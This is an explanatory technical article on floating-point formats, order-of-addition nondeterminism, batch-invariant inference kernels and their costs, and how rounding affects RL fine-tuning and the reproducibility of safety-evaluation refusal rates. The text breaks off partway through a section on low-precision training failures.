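# Numerical precision and nondeterminism in RL fine-tuning and safety evaluation

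## Number formats, rounding, and the two programs that run a model

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed set of multiplications and additions that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. Computers store each number in a small, fixed number of bits and round the result of almost every operation. The rounded results depend on the number format, the hardware, and the order in which the hardware adds the numbers. The same weights can therefore give different answers to the same question on two machines, or on the same machine at different times.

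These differences start out tiny, and many never change the text a user sees. They matter most in reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning and safety evaluation. In RL fine-tuning, a model learns from scores on its own responses, and the differences can build up until training collapses. In safety evaluation, developers count how often a model refuses harmful requests, and a change in that count after switching hardware or number format may not reflect a real change in behaviour. Researchers have measured the training effects far more thoroughly than the safety effects, and the evidence on safety comes mostly from small open models.

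### How a computer stores a number

Floating point is scientific notation in base 2. Each number has a sign, an exponent and a mantissa. For instance, 6.5 is 110.1 in binary, or 1.101 × 2², so its exponent is 2 and its mantissa holds the digits after the point, 101. Ordinary numbers all begin with a 1 in this notation, so the format does not store that digit.

*The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026) explains that with $m$ mantissa bits, neighbouring numbers from $2^E$ up to $2^{E+1}$ are $2^{E-m}$ apart. The exponent bits set the range, the mantissa bits set the precision, and the gaps widen as the numbers grow. BF16, the 16-bit format in which developers train most language models, has seven mantissa bits. Its numbers are 1/128 apart between 1 and 2 but 1 apart between 128 and 256, so it cannot represent 200.5. When an exact result falls between two numbers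 in the format, the hardware normally returns the nearer one, or in a tie, the one whose last bit is zero.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Smallest normal number | Largest number | Next number after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 1.00000012 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | about 0.000061 | 65,504 | about 1.000977 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.0078125 |
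| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | about 0.000061 | 57,344 | 1.25 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | about 0.016 | 448 | 1.125 |
| 4-bit (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |

Of the two 16-bit formats, BF16 has more range and FP16 has more precision. Google introduced BF16 for its own chips with the same eight exponent bits as FP32, so engineers could swap it into existing training code without other changes. FP16's range is much smaller, and very small gradients become zero unless the code first multiplies them by a large factor and divides by the same factor later. But FP16 can represent eight times as many values between 1 and 2 as BF16, and this added precision is central to *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

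FP8 (8-bit floating point) has two layouts for different uses. In *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*, Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022) recommended E4M3 for weights and activations (the intermediate values passed between layers) and E5M2 for gradients, which span a wider range. DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 4 used FP8 in both training and deployment.

People accept such coarse numbers because they save energy and memory. According to figures Lemieux and Overton collected for one generation of chips, a BF16 multiplication uses about a sixth of the energy of an FP32 one. Fetching 64 bits from a GPU's main memory uses more than a thousand times as much energy as that BF16 multiplication, so most of the energy saving comes from moving fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights occupies 280 gigabytes in FP32, 140 in BF16 and roughly 35 to 40 in a 4-bit format.

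*Deciding Scale Placement in MXFP4 Dot Products with Integer Arithmetic* (2026) lists the only values in the 4-bit format as zero and the magnitudes 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To make the format usable, each block of neighbouring weights shares a multiplier, called a scale. In the current industry standard, which dates from October 2026, 32 values share an 8-bit scale. NVIDIA's variant has blocks of 16 and a finer scale, and uses a total of 4.5 bits per value according to *MXCode* (2026). If a block with a scale of 1/128 includes the weights 0.011, −0.027 and 0.0042, dividing them by the scale gives 1.408, −3.456 and 0.538, which round to 1.5, −3 and 0.5. Multiplying by the scale then gives 0.0117, −0.0234 and 0.0039, which differ from the original weights by between 7 and 13 percent.

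Converting a model's weights to fewer bits is called quantization. Unlike the rounding that happens while a model runs, quantization changes the stored weights. A 4-bit copy is therefore a separate build of the model, and it might behave differently from the original even if every later calculation were exact.

### Why the order of addition matters

In exact arithmetic, (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c). In floating point it often does not, because the computer rounds after each addition. For example, BF16 has no number between 1 and 1.0078125. Adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1.003, which rounds to 1, and adding another 0.003 gives 1 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives 1.006, which rounds to 1.0078125. In FP16, either order gives 1.0058594 because the representable numbers are closer together, but with other numbers the order can still change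 the result.

Longer sums leave more room for rounding to make the result depend on the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, added up the same eight numbers 10,000 times, shuffling them each time. Their true sum is zero, but the additions gave 102 different results, all very close to zero.

Unlike in the BF16 example, the hardware that multiplies matrices usually takes narrow inputs but keeps the running total in a wider format, often FP32, and converts it to BF16 only when writing the result to memory. Changing the order of addition then changes the total at around the seventh digit. But the conversion can magnify that difference. Totals of 1.0039061 and 1.0039064 are on opposite sides of the midpoint between the adjacent BF16 values 1 and 1.0078125, so after conversion they differ by almost one percent.

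The order of additions varies because chips add in parallel. A GPU splits a long sum across thousands of lanes and then combines the partial totals, while an ordinary processor may add the numbers one by one from end to end. Each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, is carried out by a small program called a kernel. NVIDIA's standard library contains many kernels for the same multiplication and selects one according to the chip and the shape of the matrices, so two GPU models may use different kernels, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out. Results can also differ because some hardware computes a × b + c with a single rounding and some with two, and because Apple's GPUs replace the very smallest numbers with zero, whereas NVIDIA's keep them by default.

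Results vary only when the conditions change, such as the chip, the software version, or even the number of requests in the same batch. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on one GPU, it got identical bits every time.

### From numbers to words

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a score, the logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

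$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. If only two tokens are in contention, with logits of 20.125 and 20, their probabilities are 53 and 47 percent at temperature 1, and 56 and 44 percent at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the leading token's probability approaches 100 percent. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so programs instead take the token with the largest logit, which is called greedy decoding. At any higher temperature, they draw a token at random according to the probabilities.

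Greedy decoding removes the random draw but doesn't change the arithmetic. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so the two logits in the example are adjacent values when a program stores them in BF16. If rounding raises the lower logit by one step, the tokens tie, and if it raises it by two, their order reverses. The model then appends the chosen token to the text and computes the next logits from the longer text, so one changed token can change the rest of the response.

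### Learning from scored responses

RL fine-tuning repeats a short loop. The current model, called the policy, writes several responses to each prompt in a batch. A scoring procedure gives each response a reward. For a maths problem, the procedure can be a program that checks the final answer. For open-ended conversation, it is often a reward model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a language model with a small added layer that outputs one number. Developers train the reward model on pairs of responses that people have ranked. An optimizer then adjusts the policy's weights so that high-reward responses become more probable, and the adjusted policy writes the next batch.

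The adjustment follows the policy gradient, whose oldest form has the name REINFORCE:

$$\nabla_\theta J(x,\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,\theta)}\big[\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x,\theta) \,\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $\theta$ the weights, $R$ the reward, and $J$ the average reward that training is meant to raise. The model gives the response probability $\pi(y \mid x,\theta)$, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make $y$ more likely. The formula multiplies that direction by the reward and averages over responses.

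In practice, developers subtract a baseline from each response's reward. The baseline is commonly the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. If two of four responses are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, each correct response gets 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 and each wrong one gets 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. The update then raises the probability of the correct responses and lowers that of the wrong ones, with equal weight.

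The notation $y \sim \pi$ under the expectation sign means that the responses must come from the policy being updated. Training that meets this condition is on-policy. If the responses come from another distribution, training is off-policy, and the plain formula no longer gives the right gradient on average. Large departures from on-policy training can do visible harm. In an experiment that did not involve rounding, *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on school maths problems with increasingly off-policy data, and the model lost much of its test accuracy when trained with the naive gradient.

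### Why there are two programs

Generating responses and computing the gradient suit different software, although one program could do both. *BiDiRL* (Tan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division, in which an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang generates the responses, and a training engine such as FSDP or Megatron processes them, updates the weights and sends the new weights back. The inference engine in this role is called the sampler, the training engine is called the trainer, and a response that the sampler generates for training is called a rollout.

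The model generates each response one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it, and some responses run many times longer than others. The trainer receives finished responses, so it can process all their tokens in parallel. *LoongSage* (2026) adds that rollouts may pause to call outside tools, whereas training needs many chips to compute in sync.

A specialized sampler is fast enough to justify keeping a second program alongside the trainer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, on a single GPU in three ways. A general-purpose library produced 24 tokens a second when it handled one request at a time and 654 with batches of 32, while vLLM produced 13,393, about 20 times the batched rate. The comparison does not show which of vLLM's features account for the difference. Most of the public RL frameworks that *Performance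 Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compares use a separate program for sampling. For example, verl pairs FSDP or Megatron with vLLM, SGLang or TensorRT-LLM, and slime pairs Megatron with SGLang. A few, including NeMo RL, also allow Megatron to be used for both training and sampling.

Because separate programs handle sampling and training, every sampled token has two probabilities. The sampler computes one when it generates the token, and the trainer computes another when it calculates the gradient. Even with identical weights, the two differ because the programs use different kernels and add numbers in different orders, so training that looks on-policy is slightly off-policy. The sampler may also be using older weights, since many systems let it keep generating tokens while the trainer works on an update.

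### What a safety evaluation records

A typical safety evaluation is simpler than the training loop. For each test case, it stores a prompt, the model's response and a judge's label, such as "refusal" or "compliance". The judge may be a person, a rule that looks for set phrases or, very often, another language model. The main result is a rate, such as the share of harmful prompts the model refused.

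Labelling responses is a separate computation that can change the measured result on its own. Verma applied three different rules for finding the final answer to one fixed set of responses to a maths benchmark, and accuracy ranged from 54.6 to 90.4 percent. The test did not include refusal labels, so the effect on them may differ in size. Refusal evaluations also generate responses and then label them, and numerical differences can enter at both stages. They can change the response, and if the judge is a language model, they can change its verdict on an unchanged response.

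### Three standards of reproducibility

Whether a result "reproduces" depends on what has to stay the same. The strictest standard requires the same tokens, or the same weights after training, bit for bit. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) stress in *OPEN-1B* that repeatability on one machine does not meet this standard, because a framework's deterministic mode can return the same result every time on one GPU and a different result on another GPU model. To get identical bits across NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors, they had to fix one order for every sum and one convention for every rounding choice, which made the computation slower. As a result, anyone can replay a step of their model's pretraining and check it exactly.

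A looser standard requires only that the distribution of outputs stay the same. Individual responses may differ, but over many samples the refusal rate and the frequency of rare failures must match within statistical error. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that many safety questions are about distributions, since they concern how often something happens. This argument is persuasive because a model that gives dangerous instructions once in a thousand samples may give the same harmless response every time under repeatable greedy decoding.

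The loosest standard requires only the same conclusion. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, counts an experiment as reproduced when independent investigators reach the original conclusion, even if their raw outcomes and analysis differ. Suppose a model must refuse at least 90 percent of harmful prompts to pass, and it refuses 97 percent on one server and 95 percent on another. The bits differ, and with enough prompts the distributions differ measurably, but the model passes on both servers. That may be enough for a release decision, but an engineer looking for the cause of the two-point gap needs the bits. Verma therefore advises evaluators to name the standard and its test before the run, with exact token comparison for replay, repeated runs for statistical claims, and a tolerance fixed in advance for task results.

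A result that meets any of these standards can still be wrong. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) had language models extract the structure of prompts and compared their answers with known annotations. About one in five elements that a model marked as copied from the text matched no annotation. The 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3 was more consistent between runs than the 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3, but less accurate.

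## Why the same prompt gets different answers at temperature zero

On an ordinary server, a model at temperature zero often answers the same prompt in different words, even though greedy decoding involves no random draw and a GPU that repeats one multiplication on the same numbers returns the same bits. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, to a standard SGLang server under three levels of load. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text of the response changed with the load on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. The corresponding counts for Llama-3.1-70B were 484 and 16.

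### Why thread timing is not the cause

A popular explanation is that a GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and they finish in an order that can vary from run to run. If each thread adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, an operation called an atomic add, the order of the additions varies too, and rounding makes the total depend on that order.

Thinking Machines agreed that atomic adds have this effect but pointed out that a language model's forward pass, which turns text into logits, normally contains none. A large batch involves so many separate sums that each GPU core can compute whole sums on its own. When several cores do share a sum, they can store their partial totals and combine them in a fixed order, with very little loss of speed. The main exception is a kernel that computes gradients for attention, and answering a prompt requires no gradients.

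Identical prompts sent a minute apart can produce different logits because the number of other requests on the server has changed. The server groups waiting requests into batches, so its load determines the batch size, and many kernels add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. A server that receives exactly the same requests in the same batches gives the same outputs, but each user controls only their own requests.

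Thinking Machines demonstrated the effect by multiplying a matrix of 2,048 rows by a second matrix, and then multiplying the first row alone by the same matrix. The two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669, though in exact arithmetic they would be identical. The size of the difference is not typical, because single products in the test were as large as a million. A kernel is batch-invariant if a request's result has the same bits whatever else is in the batch.

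### How batch size changes the order of addition

Normalization, matrix multiplication and attention are the three kinds of operation in a standard language model that add up long lists of numbers, and each needs its own fix for nondeterminism.

The usual normalization, RMSNorm, rescales the list of $d$ activations that represents one token:

$$y_i = \frac{w_i\, x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}}$$

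The order of addition matters in the sum under the root. With a large batch, the kernel gives each token's list to one core, which adds all the squares. With fewer tokens than cores, some cores would sit idle, so a fast kernel splits each list among several cores and adds their partial sums, which changes the order of addition. The simplest remedy is never to split the lists. Some cores are then idle during small batches, but those batches finish quickly anyway.

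In a matrix multiplication, every output number is a sum of $K$ products. The kernel cuts the output into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to a core. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, cut into tiles of 128 by 128, makes only 64 tiles, too few to use every core of a large GPU. A fast kernel may then use split-K, which divides each sum between cores and so changes the order of addition. Tile size can also change the order, because small batches run faster with small tiles, and the GPU's matrix instructions for different tile sizes can add in different orders internally. Thinking Machines avoided both problems by using one kernel configuration for every batch size, but its multiplication kernel was about 20 percent slower than NVIDIA's standard library.

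Attention is harder to make reproducible because its sums run over the text as well as over the activations. For each new token, the model computes a query, compares it with a key for every earlier token, and takes a weighted sum of the corresponding values. The engine stores keys and values in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them, so the order of addition can depend on how much of the text is already cached. Suppose a kernel processes keys in blocks of 32, and 80 tokens are cached while 48 are new. If it handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If all 128 tokens are new, it needs four. Writing the new keys and values into the cache before the attention kernel starts removes this difference, because the kernel then always processes one continuous list.

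During generation, each request contributes one query at a time, so with a long text and a small batch the kernel has to split the keys and values between cores to keep the GPU busy (split-KV). A typical kernel chooses the number of pieces based on the load and makes them equal, so it might split a text of 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 under one load and two pieces of 500 under another. Thinking Machines fixed the size of the pieces instead of their number. The same text is then split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, with the boundaries in the same places at any load.

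The request scheduler also has to keep to these boundaries. Engines often process a long prompt in chunks so that it does not hold up other requests. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the example of two 6,000-token prompts, with chunks of up to 8,192 tokens and attention pieces of 2,048. By default, SGLang would fill the first chunk with all of the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, cutting through the second prompt's second piece. The position of this cut depends on the length of the first prompt, which may come from another user. SGLang's deterministic mode keeps that piece whole by moving it to the next chunk.

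### One question asked a thousand times

Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". No single text appeared more than 78 times, so most of the variety must have arisen later, as those 992 responses diverged from one another. With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical. The test confirms that fixing the order of addition was enough to remove the variation on that server. It used only one prompt and one model, so 80 is not a general estimate of how many versions to expect.

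### What it costs

In the same article, generating 1,000 short responses from Qwen3-8B on one GPU took 26 seconds with vLLM's default settings, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version, and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel, about 62 percent longer than the default. Within weeks, LMSYS added a deterministic mode to SGLang. With its two faster attention libraries, this mode took 34 percent longer on average than SGLang's normal mode, again for Qwen3-8B on one GPU. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

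The slowdown from deterministic inference in 2026 depends heavily on the size of the deployment. With Llama-3.1-8B on one GPU, Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode raised the median response time by 39 to 49 percent, roughly in line with the 2025 figure. With Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four GPUs, the time per output token was 1.59 to 6.34 times the standard time in SGLang, and 2.83 to 10.3 times in vLLM's equivalent, batch-invariant mode. The highest multiples exaggerate how slow the kernels are, because they come from loads that the standard server could handle and the deterministic one could not, so requests queued up. *BlockLock* (2026) found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled response time for 8- and 14-billion-parameter models.

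Some of the slowdown from vLLM's batch-invariant mode may already be gone. Xin and colleagues tested version 0.26.0, which turned off vLLM's own fast routines for adding up results from several GPUs. According to vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance*, those routines now stay on and add in a fixed order, but the page doesn't include a speed figure.

Requiring determinism for some requests can also slow down others on the same server. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that required determinism forced the whole batch onto the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56 percent. *LLM-42* proposes a system that runs every request on the fast kernels, recomputes the tokens of selected requests in a fixed order, and rolls back any that differ.

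Other designs keep the fast kernels and control the conditions in which they run. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to fixed shapes and reports 15 to 324 percent more throughput than batch-invariant inference. *BlockLock* also fixes the shape of the batch, and its vLLM version adds 5.4 to 6.9 percent to response time. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels are batch-invariant on their own, but the engine chooses between them based on the batch. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they had to hold only nine values constant, such as the number of pieces into which attention is split, to get batch-invariant results. Across the two models and two engines they tested, median time per token was 8 to 11 percent above standard. The constants need to suit the traffic. Qwen3-30B-A3B took up to 4.17 times as long on long documents with settings tuned for chat as with settings tuned for long documents.

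These results suggest that the slowdown can be smaller than the 2025 estimates, though it is larger on large servers running the built-in modes. For an evaluation of a small model on one GPU, a slowdown of around 40 percent is often acceptable. A company serving a large model to the public has more reason to use one of the newer designs or accept the variation.

### Which hardware and models the modes cover

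Support for deterministic inference has widened since 2025. An earlier version of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* required NVIDIA's H- or B-series data-centre GPUs. The mode is still in beta, but it now also supports older NVIDIA GPUs with compute capability 8.0 or higher, AMD's Instinct series and Intel GPUs that can run kernels written in the Triton language. SGLang's first deterministic mode also supported AMD GPUs through Triton, but it did not support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. SGLang's current documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, includes one such model among its examples.

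Documented support does not guarantee bitwise-identical results for every model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared complete sets of logits from one GPU while varying the batch, how the prompt was split into chunks, whether the engine generated a text token by token or processed it all at once, and whether it reused part of the cache. The table shows how many comparisons matched exactly when the engines used FlashAttention 3, a common attention library.

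| Engine and mode | Model | Batch | Chunks | Generated or processed at once | Cache reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | Llama 3.1 8B | 177 of 296 | 49 of 90 | 53 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| vLLM, default | Gemma 3 4B | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
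| vLLM, batch-invariant | Gemma 3 4B | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic | Gemma 3 4B | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |

Both modes worked perfectly on Llama and failed on Gemma. Some of Gemma's layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. Whether FlashAttention 3 hides tokens outside that window depends on the longest text in the batch, and that choice also affects its tile sizes. This accounts for some of the mismatches. Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of tested models, although Gemma 2 is. The comparison was also strict, since a difference in the last bit of one logit counted as a mismatch even if the chosen token stayed the same. Still, an evaluator who turns on a deterministic mode for an unlisted model should check that it works.

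Both engines can also repeat responses at temperatures above zero by generating the random draws from a seed. But Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded responses changed in all 20 tests where another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p sampling, which restricts the draw to the most probable tokens. The responses stayed the same when every request sampled by temperature alone.

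### Differences that batch invariance does not remove

Batch invariance holds only within one serving stack, so another GPU model or software version can still change the bits.

The number of GPUs matters because large models usually spread each matrix multiplication over several of them. Each GPU computes part of every sum, and an operation called an all-reduce adds the parts. With two GPUs there is only one possible result, since $a + b$ equals $b + a$ even in floating point. With more GPUs, the result can depend on the order in which the parts are added. LMSYS found that SGLang's 2025 mode was deterministic on one or two GPUs but needed kernel changes to be deterministic on more. A standard SGLang server also switches between all-reduce methods depending on how much data the batch sends. Fixing the method makes results repeatable on a four-GPU server, but an eight-GPU server divides the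 sums differently and can still produce different results.

Mixture-of-experts models add further ways for the batch to affect a response. As Xin and colleagues explain, engines choose the settings for these layers from a table based on the number of tokens in the batch, and different settings can add numbers in a different order. Rounding can also reverse the order of two nearly equal scores when the model selects subnetworks, or experts, for a token. The token then passes through different weights, which can change the result much more than the original rounding error did. Some designs also limit how many tokens each expert may accept. Qin and colleagues note that this makes a token's computation depend on the other tokens in its batch, which would be true even with exact arithmetic.

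FP8 can also make a request's output depend on the other requests in its batch. Some FP8 schemes choose a single scale for all the activations in a batch, based on their values. One request with unusually large activations then changes how the computer rounds the other requests' activations. Fixing the order of addition doesn't prevent this, so a batch-invariant FP8 server needs a separate scale for each token or scales chosen in advance.

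### Which tokens are at risk

A small change in the logits usually has no effect on the next token. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured where it does by recording token probabilities instead of finished texts. They placed ten general-knowledge questions in batches of 2 to 16 and repeated each run 50 times, using four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on three NVIDIA GPU models and one Huawei chip. They stopped comparing a response once one run produced a different token, so the probabilities they compared always followed the same text.

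The probabilities varied most when they were between 0.1 and 0.9, and hardly at all near 0 or 1. The logits themselves varied by similar amounts throughout, so the difference comes from the softmax function. With two candidate tokens, the probability $p$ of the first depends only on the gap $g$ between their logits, and

$$\frac{dp}{dg} = p(1-p)$$

A change of 0.125 in the gap moves a probability of 0.5 by about 0.03, but moves a probability of 0.99 by only about 0.001. About nine in ten of the recorded probabilities were close to zero, so most barely moved and only around 1 percent varied by as much as 0.05.

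The pattern was nearly the same for all four models, all four chips, and versions of Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. So if one model's text is less stable than another's, the less stable model probably writes longer responses or has more near-ties between its most likely tokens. Fu and colleagues suggest that an evaluator could estimate the risk of differing outputs from the probabilities in a single run. Their experiments used only BF16 and single GPUs, so outputs may vary more on multi-GPU servers.

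Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, counted the tokens that changed when a model processed a text in a batch instead of alone. As a control, they ran each text alone twice, and the two runs never differed. For Qwen2.5-0.5B in FP16, batches of 32 changed the leading token at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19 percent. In all 62 cases, the two largest logits had been less than 0.05 apart, a gap found at only 4.3 percent of all positions.

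In a comparison of number formats on one GPU, 320 tokens changed in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. The smallest change that batching made to the gap was eight times larger in BF16 than in FP16, and 8,192 times larger in FP16 than in FP32, exactly the ratios expected from the formats' 7, 10 and 23 mantissa bits. Running the whole model in FP32 removed the changed tokens in this test, but it takes roughly twice the memory and computation by the paper's estimate and would not make the logits bit-identical.

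Batch size itself had little effect in Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's measurements. The typical size of the disturbance varied by only 3 percent between batches of 2 and 64, whereas Fu and colleagues found that it grew with the batch. This might be because Fu and colleagues used ordinary questions of different lengths, while Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty used texts of one fixed length.

The results depended heavily on that fixed length. With texts of 256 tokens in BF16, batching changed the gap between the two leading logits at 54 to 55 percent of positions. With 384 tokens, it changed about as many in batches of 8 or 16, but none in batches of 32. With 512 tokens, it changed none at any of the three batch sizes. The GPU library most likely happened to use the same order of addition for those shapes. An evaluator who tested only 512-token texts would have concluded that the server was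 deterministic. A measured rate of changed tokens therefore means little unless the report also gives the text length and batch size. Even then, lengths at which batching changed nothing here may give different results on another GPU or with another model.

### Training a model to have fewer close decisions

Since only close decisions are at risk, developers could try to train a model to make fewer of them. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty did this by adding a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

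$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \max\big(0,\; m - (\ell^{(1)} - \ell^{(2)})\big)$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token, $\ell^{(1)}$ and $\ell^{(2)}$ are the two largest logits, $m$ is the target margin between them, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero once the gap reaches $m$, which was set to twice the 99.9th percentile of the measured change in the gap caused by batching. Because that percentile already describes the gap and not a single logit, the factor of two is more a safety allowance than a necessity. In a separate sweep over margins, though, a factor of two gave the largest reduction in close decisions per unit of lost prediction quality.

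They then fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K and compared different margins:

| Margin | Changed tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 197 | 35.9% |
| 0.375 | 177 | 34.7% |
| 0.75 | 139 | 33.5% |
| 1.5 | 128 | 33.1% |

The largest margin in the table reduced changed tokens by 35 percent and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. The smallest reduced changed tokens by only 10 percent and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, a drop that could easily be chance. The paper's summary lists the accuracy loss for the 35 percent reduction as 1.3 to 2.9 points, which makes the loss look smaller than it was.

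After training with the largest margin, 38 percent of responses still differed between a batch of 1 and a batch of 32, down from 54 percent. Training makes close decisions rarer but doesn't change the GPU's rounding, so the remaining ones are just as easy to reverse. The median gap at which tokens changed was 0.125 with every margin. The benefit was also confined to the kind of text used in training. After training on school maths, the model's responses to a set of programming problems diverged slightly more often than before.

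## Rounding error and run-to-run variation in training

A rounding error during training can enter the weights and affect every later step, whereas an error made while answering a prompt affects only that response, because the weights stay fixed. Low precision can damage training in three main ways: updates may be too small to change the weights, numbers may fall outside the format's range, and errors may accumulate in one direction. Even when training succeeds, rounding can cause two runs with identical settings to produce different models.

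### Updates too small to register

An optimizer changes each weight by a small amount, often thousands of times smaller than the weight. Near 0.02, BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so if an update adds 0.000001 to a weight of that size, the result rounds back to the old weight. Ten thousand such updates should raise the weight from 0.02 to 0.03, but rounding after each one leaves it unchanged.

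The standard remedy is to keep a master copy of the weights in FP32, where numbers near 0.02 are only about 0.000000002 apart. The optimizer adds every update to the master copy, which the program then rounds to 16 bits for the next forward and backward pass. In the example, the BF16 weight stays the same for about 60 updates, then moves by one step when the master weight passes the midpoint between two BF16 numbers.

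Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017) introduced this method for FP16 in *Mixed Precision Training*. Their Mandarin speech recognition model matched ordinary FP32 training when they kept a master copy, but lost 80 percent of its accuracy in relative terms when they updated the FP16 weights directly. The master copy takes extra memory, but the activations in their models used far more, so storing those in 16 bits still roughly halved total memory use.

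Small learning rates make lost updates more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats FP32 master weights as essential for RL, but notes that short supervised fine-tuning with a large learning rate often works in BF16 alone.

Small contributions can also disappear before the optimizer step, when a program adds up gradients. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes this happening while NVIDIA pretrained a model with 550 billion parameters. To speed up training, NVIDIA had switched part of the gradient addition for the output layer from FP32 to BF16. The model had two extra modules that predicted tokens further ahead, each with a weight of 0.05 in the loss. BF16 rounding removed most of their contribution to the output layer's gradient. The loss of one module began to spike, and after about 8 trillion tokens the whole run diverged, meaning its loss rose instead of falling.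 After NVIDIA went back to an earlier checkpoint and restored FP32 addition, the run became stable again.

### Numbers outside the format's range

A number too large for its format overflows to infinity, and one too small underflows to zero. FP16 is prone to both because of its narrow range. Its smallest positive number is about 0.00000006, and many gradients are smaller than that.

Loss scaling moves gradients into the range FP16 can represent. The program multiplies the loss by a factor before the backward pass, and by the chain rule every gradient grows by the same factor. For example, FP16 rounds a gradient of 0.00000002 to zero, but multiplying by 4,096 makes it about 0.00008, which FP16 can represent. The program then divides the gradients by 4,096 in FP32 before updating the weights. When Narang and colleagues trained an image detector in FP16, the run diverged without scaling, but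 a factor of 8 was enough to match the accuracy of FP32.

If the factor is too large, gradients overflow, and a single update with infinite values ruins the weights. Current programs therefore check the gradients at every step. If any have overflowed, the program skips the update and lowers the factor. After a set number of steps without overflow, it raises the factor again. One factor may not suit every layer. In a worked example in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a factor of 65,536 kept most of the first layer's gradients from becoming zero, but more than a third still did.

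BF16's wider range makes loss scaling unnecessary, but some RL developers have returned to FP16 for its extra precision.

### Errors that accumulate in one direction

Rounding errors do little harm if they are as likely to be positive as negative, because they largely cancel. Ten thousand one-unit errors with random signs typically add up to about 100 units, but ten thousand with the same sign add up to 10,000.

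In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) found that a bias of this kind caused a failure that users had been reporting for more than two years. When they trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in BF16 with the attention library FlashAttention, the loss fell normally for several thousand steps and then exploded. They replayed the same data in the same order while changing one part of the computation at a time. The failure still occurred when only the second layer used FlashAttention, but not when they computed one product, the weighted sum of the values, in FP32.

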